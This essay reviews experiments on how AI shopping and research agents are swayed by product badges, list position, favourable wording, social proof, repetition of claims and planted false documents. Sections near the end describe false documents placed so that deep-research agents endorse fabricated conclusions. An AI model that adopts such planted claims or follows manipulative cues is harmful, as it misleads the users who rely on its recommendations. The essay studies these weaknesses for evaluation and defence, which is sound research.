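The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven language models, using six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. They tested every cue on GPT-4o, the reference model. When a description of some headphones included "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", GPT-4o picked them in all 144 trials at equal prices. It still picked them slightly more than half the time at a 12% premium, but less than half the time at 18%. Linear interpolation puts the even split at a 12.9% premium, or about $17 on $130 headphones. GPT-4o would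 therefore be as likely to recommend the pair with the sentence at $147 as the matching pair without it at $130. The buyer would see the recommendation and the price, but not that the sentence had offset the extra $17.

GPT-4o chose the product with the cue in at least 95% of equal-price trials under six different conditions, so a test using only equal prices would have made all six look about equally strong. But their price-equivalents, meaning the price differences that would offset them, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. "Only a few left in stock" had the lowest, and a claim to be the number one best seller, with over 100,000 customers, had the highest. GPT-4o even chose the product with a neutral factual sentence in nearly every equal-price trial, though that sentence was worth only 2%. Almost any extra sentence will decide between otherwise identical products, even one that a small price difference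 would outweigh.

Price can reverse the ranking of two cues. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with a low-stock notice in 95% of trials. It chose a product described by how many buyers keep it over one described by how many return it in only 72%. Yet in price terms, the low-stock notice was worth 1.6% and the favourable wording 22.3%. If each cue had a fixed effect and the model had a fixed sensitivity to price, the cue that won more often would always be worth more, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The favourable wording may have a strong effect for some products or in some positions and hardly any in others, or it may change how sensitive the model is to price.

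The value of popularity claims also rose unevenly. "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" 1.3%, but claims of 10,000 and 100,000 customers were worth 12.9% and 21.4%. The last two claims also called the product a best seller, so the numbers alone may not explain the jump. The extra text doesn't explain it either, because the 10,000-customer claim was still worth 10.6% against a neutral sentence of the same length.

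### Why the models can't be ranked by price-equivalent

The table gives price-equivalents for headphones as percentages. The second column shows how often each model picked the more expensive of two otherwise identical products when their prices differed by 10% and no cue was present.

| Model | Picks the dearer product | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Low stock | Expert recommendation | Favourable wording |
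|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9 | 21.4 | 1.6 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0 or less | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110 | over 110 | 1.2 | 1.9 | over 110 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

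In the simplest version of the model, a cue's price-equivalent is its pull divided by the agent's sensitivity to price, so any pull looks large when that sensitivity is low. Nova Micro kept recommending the best seller at more than twice the price of an otherwise identical product, but it also picked the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time, so price barely affected its choices. An expert's recommendation did attract Claude Sonnet at equal prices, but it offset a price difference of only 1.6% because Sonnet reacted sharply to small price differences. That sensitivity is still reassuring for the user, since it limits how much a seller can overcharge her.

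The low-stock notice was the only cue worth almost nothing to every model. Claude Sonnet avoided it, choosing the product with the notice in only 19% of equal-price trials. However, Buecheler and colleagues tested only one wording, and a more specific or urgent one might work better.

Jev, which was tested in addition to the seven language models, returns a probability for each option and generates no text. For several cues, it too chose the cued product in every equal-price trial, and raising the price again revealed differences between those cues. So the ceiling isn't limited to models that write out an answer.

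The seventh language model, Llama-3.1-8B, isn't in the table because it chose the first option about 97% of the time. Averaged over both orders, its choices were close to 50:50, which could be mistaken for indifference to every cue.

Reporting these numbers with decimal places overstates their precision. The price-equivalents of strong cues moved by up to 8 points when the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning. Values for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. The measure is too coarse to reliably distinguish 13% from 16%, though it can distinguish 13% from 2%.

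Testing one cue at a time is precise enough to be useful to a seller. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine cues on five pairs of headphones, then measured the best one again in new trials. Its effect was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. They found no sign that cues strengthen or weaken each other when combined. That would make a seller's planning easier, but six product pairs are too few to rule out moderate interactions.

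### Hotels, and a smaller position effect

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels. For each hotel they randomised the price, guest rating, number and age of reviews, chain membership, environmental certification, whether the management replied to reviews, and the hotel's place in the list. The request came from a budget family, an environmentally minded couple or a business traveller, and they worded it in nine ways. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data.

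Rating and price mattered most. A top rating raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. Environmental certification added 11.6 points and many reviews added 8.3, while belonging to a chain subtracted 1.8. Replies from management, which consultants encourage hotels to publish, made no detectable difference. The models also adapted to the traveller, with price counting most for the budget family and certification for the environmentally minded couple.

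Averaged over the models, position effects were only 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night, or roughly a tenth of a full step in guest rating. One model had a position effect of about 26 points. That model alone would contribute about 2 points to an equally weighted average of twelve models, so the order of the hotels must have had very little effect on most of the others.

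This is hard to reconcile with ACES, where a better row offset a doubling of the price for two of the three models. Part of the gap comes from how each team reports its results. The 77:23 split applies to identical products, whereas Baig and colleagues average over hotels that often differed greatly in rating and price, and moving a bad hotel to the top of the list won't get it chosen. Averaging over models also hides cases where they favor different positions. But the price-equivalent audit used near-identical products and also found a small effect for most of its models. The first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price to the models that responded to price, and 14% to GPT-4o mini. The three experiments used different models, numbers of options and page formats, so we can't tell which of these differences produced the large effects in ACES. It is safest to assume that a position effect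 applies only to the model and kind of page tested.

Wadi and Ma, in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, suggest another possible reason for the disagreement. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much intermediate reasoning a model produces before it acts. Position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. It also affected which listings the agents inspected, and those in the middle of the page fared worst. More reasoning could therefore reduce the effect of position on an agent's choice among the products it has inspected, without helping those it never opened.

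The hotel audit also compared the reasons the models gave with the features that affected their choices. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. But list position and number of reviews affected the choices without appearing in the explanations, which cited hotel brands far more often than the brands' tiny effect would warrant.

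### Whether the agent is right to follow the cue

Some of these effects may not be biases. Under Bayes' rule, an agent may be right to treat badges and endorsements as evidence. Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge that a price-equivalent doesn't show that a response is irrational.

Much of the evidence supports the objection. The models in ACES preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed. They were also more likely to choose a product endorsed by the shop, which may know things about its products that a buyer doesn't, and less likely to choose one with a tag that shows only that somebody paid. Off-topic praise is an even better test. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o on headphones but only 1.9% on coffee machines. With suitable experts in place of the audio experts, the value on coffee machines rose to 21.6%. A model that merely reacted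 to the words "recommended" and "experts" would have responded to both versions. When prices were equal, Jev never chose the coffee machine recommended by audio experts.

But sound inference can't explain the effect of favourable wording. When one product's description said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% premium for the first wording on headphones and more than 26% on coffee machines. Both descriptions give the same return rate, so the mention of returns is no reason to think one product has more of them. GPT-4o's choices changed when the same number was worded more favourably, but not when the researchers turned a percentage into a fraction or put a rating on a different scale. This is what one would expect if it had learned human reactions from human text. The wording had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B or Jev, so a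 model can do the task without this error.

Preferences based on position are harder to justify. An agent could reasonably favor the top row because pages often list better matches first. But that does little to justify Claude Sonnet 4's tendency to avoid the left-hand column or the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the bottom row, and it doesn't explain why the preference persists after an instruction to ignore position.

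The models also made mistakes even when the best choice required no inference. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues offered them products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o failed 25% of the time. Newer models did better on price, but when one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than its otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 still chose another one in 28.7% of trials. The models made fewer errors when the differences were larger. When an agent overlooks small advantages, position and wording can have more influence on its choice.

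The objection therefore shows that not every response to a badge is a bias, but it doesn't defend the agents' behaviour in general. GPT-4o sensibly discounted irrelevant experts, yet it also paid more for a product when its return rate was reworded.

### From one screen to a real shop

The choices in these experiments are much simpler than real shopping. The agent in ACES saw one screen and could not open a product's page or read its reviews. The models in the price-equivalent audit saw two descriptions and had to answer with one word, "Left" or "Right". An agent on the web can check a best-seller claim against other sites, which might weaken the claim's effect. It also sees cues on every page it visits, and their effects may add up. Neither ACES nor the price-equivalent audit shows which effect is larger. ABxLab, a related experiment, also tested people, so it is covered with the comparisons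 between agents and humans.

The wording of the request also matters. In ACES, agents had to choose a good product for a typical person, which left them free to be swayed by anything on the page. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models in their study made almost no mistakes. That test varied only the order of the products, so a strong badge might still override a stated requirement. But the result suggests that sellers have less influence when a user asks for "a quiet kettle under £50" than when the user asks for "a good kettle".

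The large numbers of trials can also make the results seem more general than they are. ACES used 64 listings, and the 113,472 trials of the price-equivalent audit covered only 12 pairs of products, all household electronics. Repeating a choice thousands of times gives a precise estimate for the products tested but adds little evidence about other kinds, such as toothpaste or insurance.

Most of the models are also old. ACES already classed GPT-4o, the reference model for the price-equivalents, as an earlier model, and the three main models in ACES now have successors. A single update switched one model's preference from the bottom row to the top, so the coefficients can't be applied to the agents people use today. The methods can still be reused, and Buecheler and colleagues have published their prompts, product descriptions and code so that others can run the audit on new models.

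## Experiments that compare agents with people

An agent that prefers products with a best-seller badge may just be choosing as its user would have. Allouah and colleagues found large position effects in AI shoppers, but that finding alone can't show whether delegating a purchase makes the user easier or harder to influence. To find out, researchers have to give people and agents the same choice, and it is hard to make the human and agent versions comparable.

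### Seventeen models and thirty people

For *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, a tool that sits between a website and an agent and rewrites each page before the agent receives it. They used it on a test shop. In each trial, they opened two product pages in separate browser tabs and told the agent to put the best product in the cart. The agent received each page's code as text, without pictures, and could take at most ten actions.

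The 50 product pairs were realistic alternatives from the same category, with ratings no more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices no more than 50% apart. The researchers wrote ten cue texts, two of each kind:

- authority: a recommendation by leading experts, or by the review site Wirecutter
- social proof: a best-seller claim, or a count of more than 50,000 buyers
- scarcity: an offer that ends within the hour, or a limited edition
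- negative framing: a newer version exists, or the shop takes no returns
- incentives: free shipping, or two for the price of one

Every pair of products appeared with every text in three versions, with the cue on one product, the other, or neither, which made 1,500 combinations. The study tested 17 models on these combinations, and follow-up experiments brought the total to more than 80,000 trials. For the human baseline, 30 people recruited online each made 50 choices between the same products through a simpler interface.

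The table shows each effect for people and seven of the models, as the gap in percentage points between the two products' shares of choices. An effect of 10 points means the product with the feature won about 55% of choices and its rival about 45%, other things being equal. A negative figure under "Seen first" means the model more often chose the product it saw second.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Cue | Cue, with ratings and prices equal |
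|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

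In the only condition that Cherep and colleagues also tested on people, nine of the 17 models responded to the cues less than people did. GPT-4.1 Nano hardly responded to anything except order, choosing the product it saw first about 94% of the time. The results for cues therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the agents' biases "exceed human susceptibility across all measured dimensions".

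The conclusion fits better when the four effects are averaged, as the researchers also do, with people scoring about 7 points and the models between 13 and 31. But that average counts a preference for cheaper or better-rated products as a weakness, although most users would want an agent to have it. About two-thirds of the 13 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lowest-scoring model, come from a preference for whichever product it saw second. Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings are often a poor guide to a product's quality, so an agent can rely on them too much. That is a fair criticism of the several agents that treated a small difference in ratings as decisive, but it has little to do with persuasion.

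The human figures are also imprecise. Only the cue had a statistically significant effect on people, and only barely. The estimate was 9.9 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 20. The effects for six models were clearly above that range. GPT-5's effect, at 13.4 points, falls within it, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 responds more than people do. Each cue text appeared in only 100 human choices, and most of the human effect seems to come from the Wirecutter recommendation.

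Wirecutter had the largest effect on the models, as it did on people. The two-for-one offer came second, and it is a good reason to choose a product because it halves the price per item. The best-seller claim came third. Some changes to pictures may also work on both people and models. On their project page, Cherep and colleagues describe a later experiment in which an image-editing model repeatedly altered product photos until they attracted other models more. The altered photos worked on people as well, so a seller who tunes her photos for agents may also win over some human shoppers.

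The last column of the table shows the results when ratings and prices were equal. For o3, the cue's effect rose from 7.7 points to 18.7 when only the ratings matched, and to 48.4 when the prices matched too. o3 seems to follow a rule of thumb, choosing by rating, then by price if the ratings are equal, and then by the cue if nothing else separates the products. In a separate test, even doubling a price had only a modest effect, so the models seem to respond more to which product is cheaper than to the size of the difference. With ratings and prices equal, every cue text had a significant average effect, including both scarcity texts. This matches the price-equivalent audit, where even a low-stock notice could break a tie for GPT-4o.

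People never saw the pairs with equal ratings and prices, so it would be wrong to compare GPT-4o's 62.1 points with the human 9.9, because people might also rely much more on a badge when ratings and prices don't help them choose. Human results also seem to depend on the task. Cherep and colleagues cite experiments in which the first of two items gained around 30% from its position, far more than the 4 points in their own sample.

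In all of these trials, the agents knew nothing about the user. The researchers then gave six of the models a one-sentence description of her. If it said that she didn't trust experts' recommendations, the cue lost nearly all its effect, and sometimes it made the agent less likely to choose the recommended product. If it said that she valued such recommendations highly, the agent chose the recommended product almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. Descriptions of her budget and her views on ratings had the same all-or-nothing effect.

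One sentence from a user may be enough to make her agent ignore the cues she wants it to ignore. But the agent can also overreact to a preference she mentions in passing. A user who says she values experts may still care about price. The experiment didn't include people shopping for someone else with the same descriptions, so it doesn't show whether a human assistant would overreact in the same way.

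### Does a bigger shift mean a stronger bias?

Cherep, Singh and Maes had already called agents "hypersensitive" to nudges in the title of a 2025 paper, which followed a related study in 2024. Both studies used a controlled decision task and, according to Cherep and colleagues' summary, found that nudges moved models more than people. A nudge can move a chooser further because the chooser gives cues too much weight, as "hypersensitive" suggests, but also simply because its choices are less random.

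A two-product version of the conditional logit from the mock-shop experiment makes this clear. Let d be how much more appealing product A is than product B, and let s be the noise, meaning everything that makes the same chooser decide differently from one occasion to the next. Then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)).

Suppose two products are equally appealing and a badge adds 0.4 units to the appeal of one of them. For an erratic chooser, with noise of 1, the badge raises that product's share from 50% to 60%. For a steadier chooser, with noise of 0.2, it raises the share from 50% to 88%, even though the badge adds the same appeal in both cases.

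Stable differences between people have a similar effect on a group's results. Suppose half of the participants prefer product A by 2 units and the other half prefer B by the same amount, with noise of 1. Product A again starts with 50% of the choices, but the same badge now raises its share to only about 54%, because most participants already have a strong preference. Runs of one model all share a single set of preferences, whereas people's preferences differ, so the badge's average effect could be smaller for people even if each person were as easy to sway as the model.

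Part of the difference in noise may come from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token and has no equivalent in people. Cherep and colleagues set it to 0.1 wherever they could, which makes a model's output more repeatable, and to 1 for OpenAI's reasoning models.

If a model's choices differed from people's only in how noisy they were, every effect on the model would be the same multiple of the human effect. This holds when effects are measured in log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], because dividing the noise by some number multiplies every effect on that scale by the same number. For Claude Sonnet 4, the cue's effect was 3.9 times the human one and the effect of a lower price was 3.6 times, as expected from a chooser with the same priorities as people and about a quarter of the noise. The effect of a higher rating, however, was about 10 times the human one.

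The mismatch is greater for o3, which responded about 21 times as strongly as people to ratings and 1.6 times as strongly to price, but only 0.8 times as strongly to cues. Less noise can't produce that pattern. The temperature setting can't either, because the models with the two largest rating effects, o3 and o4 Mini, both ran at a temperature of 1. These ratios are rough, since the human effects of price and rating were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Still, they suggest that the models in this experiment differed from people most in how much they relied on ratings, and that some of them gave cues less weight relative to ratings than people did.

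Price-equivalents avoid the problem because noise affects the cue and the price difference equally, so it cancels out. But the price-equivalent audit had no human participants. Running it on people would be one of the more useful next steps, since it would show whether a best-seller claim is worth more money to an agent than to the user who will pay.

If a badge raises the chance that an agent picks a seller's product from 50% to 88%, the seller gains those sales whether the agent gives badges great weight or just chooses consistently. The distinction matters more to anyone who wants to fix the agent. Making its choices more random would bring the effects of cues closer to those measured in people, but it would also make the agent miss good offers more often.

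### Preselected groceries and dual-process theory

Dual-process theory also predicts which cues should work on a careful chooser. It distinguishes quick, automatic thinking, which psychologists often call System 1, from slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2. The standard example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but working it through gives 5 cents.

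Hansen and Jespersen (2013) divided nudges into two types. Type 1 nudges act on automatic thinking, as when a buyer gets a preselected option by doing nothing. Type 2 nudges give people something to reflect on, such as what other customers chose. More thought should therefore weaken the effect of a preselected option, because a person who compares the products may find a reason to switch. But it could strengthen the effect of a social cue, because the cue only influences people who take it in.

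Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested this by switching models' reasoning off or setting it to high. They claim only that these settings might produce patterns of behaviour like those of two systems of thought, not that a model has two such systems. As a check, they had the models count letters in words, a task that needs step-by-step work. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it.

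The main experiment used a rebuilt version of an online grocery shop from an earlier study of people. Each agent shopped for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories: tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee, milk and pasta. In one version of the shop, one product in each category was already selected. In another, one product was labelled as having the category's highest customer satisfaction rate. A third version had no nudge. The target product alternated between the two options, so an agent unaffected by the nudge would pick it half the time. The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models, a large and a small one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With six choices per agent, this gave 21,600 choices.

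The human data come from *Who can be nudged?*, by Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, which had 519 German participants in one experiment and 1,042 in another. The table shows how often each group chose the nudged product. The human percentages are converted from the study's regression coefficients, and those for experiment 2 apply to participants who received no extra instructions.

| Nudge | People, experiment 1 | People, experiment 2 | Agents, no reasoning | Agents, high reasoning |
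|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected product | 62% | 61% | 92% | 86% |
| Social cue | 58% | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Both together | 71% | 70% | not tested | not tested |

As the theory predicts, reasoning weakened the effect of the preselected option and strengthened the effect of the social cue. Agents without reasoning already followed the social cue 96% of the time, so the increase was small in absolute terms, but the share of choices that went against the cue fell by about half.

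Both results may depend heavily on individual models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, so the nudge no longer had any effect. In a plain average over six models, that drop alone would lower the result by 6 points, the size of the whole decline. GPT-5.4-mini went from following the social cue 91% of the time to 99%, which would account for more than one point of the two-point average rise. This arithmetic is approximate because the published averages come from a statistical model. Halimeh and colleagues found that the weaker effect of preselection was concentrated in the large models and the stronger effect of the social cue in the small ones, a pattern they hadn't predicted and treat as tentative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the social cue in every choice at both settings, so reasoning could not have raised its rate.

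The theory fits people less well than it fits the agents. In their second experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their choices in writing and that an expert committee would rate their arguments. These participants spent about 33 seconds longer in the shop and wrote roughly twice as much about their choices, but the effect of neither nudge changed. Participants who generally enjoy hard thinking were slightly less likely to accept preselected products in the first experiment, but not in the second.

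Other studies of people suggest the same about preselected options. Van Gestel, Adriaanse and de Ridder (2021), in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?*, found that the effect was just as strong when participants had to concentrate on something else, and that deliberation didn't weaken it. Schär (2021), in *Social Pressure on Heavy Thinkers?*, studied social cues and found that people who liked hard thinking more were 29.1% less likely to select the nudged option, whereas reasoning had the opposite effect on the agents.

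The agents behaved roughly as dual-process theory predicts people will, but the people mostly didn't. However, half a minute of extra attention is a much milder treatment than turning on a model's reasoning, and the experimenters did not assign people a liking for hard thinking. Even so, it would be a mistake to explain the agents' results by saying that they deliberate as people do. They may have learned the pattern from human writing about deliberation, or reasoning may simply lead them to use whatever evidence is on the page.

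I think the second explanation deserves more attention than Halimeh and colleagues give it.

A customer satisfaction rate is evidence about quality, and the shop gave little other information besides a picture and a short description. The agents also had no tastes of their own to weigh against the rate, and their instructions didn't include anyone's preferences. A person buying coffee for friends probably knows whether she likes a dark roast.

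The sizes of the effects support this reading. On the log-odds scale, preselection moved the agents about four and a half times as much as it moved people, and the social cue moved them about nine times as much. If the agents were only less random than people, the two ratios should be about the same. But the agents gave extra weight to the social cue, which contained information about the product. Accepting a preselected product is harder to defend, since the user had asked the agent to learn about the products and choose the one it preferred.

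Preselection is also a familiar way to trick people, for example when a travel site adds insurance that the customer didn't ask for. Halimeh and colleagues tested a more innocent use of it, in which both products in each pair suited the task, so the user lost little or nothing if the agent kept the preselected tomatoes. The experiment can't show whether an agent would remove unwanted insurance more reliably than its user would. The researchers also leave open how agents respond to deceptive visual designs and scarcity cues. ABxLab's false urgency is closer to deception, but it is a single line of text, without the hidden buttons and confusing menus that make some sites hard for people to use. A fair test would give agents and people the same misleading checkout and count how many in each group paid for something unwanted.

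### Long lists and popular songs

In ABxLab, people saw only two products, and the order made little difference to them. Order matters more in long lists, because reading to the end takes effort. Wadi and Ma compared their AI shoppers with field data on human consumers and found that the agents searched more extensively. Both groups were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the drop was smaller for the agents.

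The shape of the effect also differed, since agents neglected the middle of the page and the human data didn't show this pattern. Higher reasoning effort reduced the neglect in every model that had it. A seller near the bottom of the page may do better with agents than with people, while how well one in the middle does may depend on how the user has configured the agent. The human data came from real shoppers and the agent data from an experiment, so differences in the shops or the tasks could explain part of the gap.

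The main result of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is that agents follow the crowd more than people do. People again had the stronger position bias, this time on a list of 48 songs. The experiment was modelled on Music Lab, a 2006 study in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts divided participants among separate online markets, or "worlds", and let them listen to unknown songs and download those they liked. In some worlds participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and in one they couldn't. If people download songs partly because others have, different songs should become hits in different worlds.

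Hashemi and colleagues used new, computer-generated songs and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In the weak-influence condition, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order. In the strong-influence condition, the most recommended songs also came first. The experiment used thirteen models, with 12,960 agents per model.

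The researchers measured herding by comparing each song's share of recommendations in a world with visible counts, p, with its share in the world without them, q. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the songs, which is zero if the counts don't change the shares. For example, if two songs each get half of the recommendations without counts, but 90% and 10% with them, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural logarithms.

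The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models without reasoning diverged two to three times as far as reasoning models. Early choices also mattered more to the agents. Under weak influence, the human market shares correlated much more strongly with the songs' appeal in the independent world (0.74) than with the choices of the first 30 participants (0.32). For 12 of the 13 models, the correlation with the first 30 agents' choices was stronger.

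Human markets also tended to recover from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones. The models' markets did not recover consistently, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A longer experiment might have shown a recovery.

Position makes it harder to compare people and agents under strong influence. When the titles were in random order without counts, most models chose about equally often from every part of the list, while people strongly favoured the top. If the list is sorted by popularity, a person who reads only the first few titles will help the leading songs even if she ignores the counts. Some of what looks like human herding may therefore be position bias, in which case the true difference between people and agents is larger than the measured one. This assumes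 that position still has little effect on the models when counts are shown. If the counts make them favour the top, position could explain part of their herding too. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first, which would separate the effect of position from that of popularity.

The human benchmark is also 20 years old and comes from a different task. People listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could sample as many songs as they liked, and in the weak-influence condition they saw a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues call the benchmark qualitative and say that only a matched human experiment could rule out these differences as the cause. It is unknown how much of the ninefold gap comes from differences between agents and people and how much comes from the task.

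More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. This seems to conflict with the grocery experiment, where large models followed the social cue more than small ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was tested in both experiments, always chose the grocery product with the highest satisfaction rate, yet under strong influence its song markets varied slightly less from world to world than the human ones. It may have relied less on social cues when recommending songs because it had read the lyrics, whereas for groceries it had only a picture and a brief description.

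## Experiments on what arguments and sources models believe

Sometimes a user wants an answer instead of a product. If she asks whether aspartame causes cancer, her agent will find pages on both sides, and its answer will depend on whose claims it accepts.

### Relevance and credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) was an early test of which real web pages models believe when the pages disagree. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, and the researchers searched Google for pages on each side and cut each page down to the passage that best matched the question. A model then read one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and answered using only those two. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers ran every pairing in both orders and tested each passage against at least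 five opposing passages.

The researchers then edited the "yes" passages. Some edits added features that people look for when they judge a website, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. These edits made no difference or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that only thanked the reader. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they just added one sentence.

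Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore the marks of credibility that people value. However, they relied on earlier studies for what people value and didn't show people the same passages. They also removed web addresses, dates and headings, so a model often couldn't tell who had published a passage. The experiment is therefore better evidence about credible-sounding prose than about credible sources. The models date from 2023, and even then a passage's similarity to the question didn't predict GPT-4's choices, unlike those of the other models.

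### Who makes a claim, and how often it appears

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested sources directly. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, building or event, so the models couldn't already know the answer. If C is the pair of tables without sources and C′ is the same pair with a source named for each, then

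source preference for A = P(A | C′) − P(A | C).

Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% chance without sources, and 65% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs answer B. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference, though most models slightly preferred women as sources. The human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite found that people give men more credibility.

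Repetition reversed these preferences. When two social media users supplied identical tables and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, all 13 models sided with the users, an average shift of 34 points. The shift was still 30 points when one user's table simply appeared twice. But when both users' names appeared above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded far more to the number of copies than to the number of people who agreed.

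People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which they rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it even once before. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. All of these models had to pick an answer without reasoning, so an agent that has time to compare its sources might do better. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences between sources sometimes completely override the content, and that simple prompts often fail to remove these preferences.

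### False documents in a research report

Deep research agents search repeatedly, read what they find and write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and put false documents among the material available to such agents. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. Across two open-source agent frameworks, each running three models, 54.7% of reports failed when a false document was present, and none failed without one.

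In the open-source agents, the rate rose only slightly with more documents, to 61.0% with three, and was 58.3% with five. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, it doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The small increase in the open-source agents doesn't contradict the repetition result, because Schuster and colleagues always set the repeated claim against an explicit competing claim. Some of the false conclusions here concerned findings or events that never existed, which few web pages deny, so one document may be all the evidence an agent finds.

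The table shows how often reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents came from different kinds of source.

| False documents presented as | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
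| News article, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

These agents respond to signs of credibility, unlike the models of 2023. This is only a partial improvement, because anyone can format a false claim as a research paper. The agents also adopted claims from blogs more often than claims from news articles, which is hard to justify on grounds of reliability.

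The agents' models could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools had each classified it as misleading, and those five included all three models that ran the open-source agents. The same models could still adopt a document's conclusion when writing a report. In one of the two frameworks, an instruction to verify evidence lowered the adoption rate from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

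### Why agents stop checking

*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 questions whose answers an agent must piece together from records, helps to explain this gap. In one question, the agent must find which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It can work out the right company from the certificates and delivery logs, but no document states the answer. The researchers then add a trade-publication review that names the wrong company.

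A single false page cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 96% to 26% and GPT-5.4's from 82% to 16%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 both fell from more than 80% to 1%. Most of the new errors repeated the page's answer.

An agent can fail here by not finding the records that refute the page, or by finding them and not using them. Let r be the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops searching, d₀ the probability that it gives the false answer if it doesn't, and d₁ the same probability if it does. Then

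P(false answer) = (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁.

Even an agent that always uses a refutation correctly can give false answers if it stops searching too soon. Suppose it needs four more searches to refute the page, has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, and gives the false answer whenever it stops early. It will be wrong 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time.

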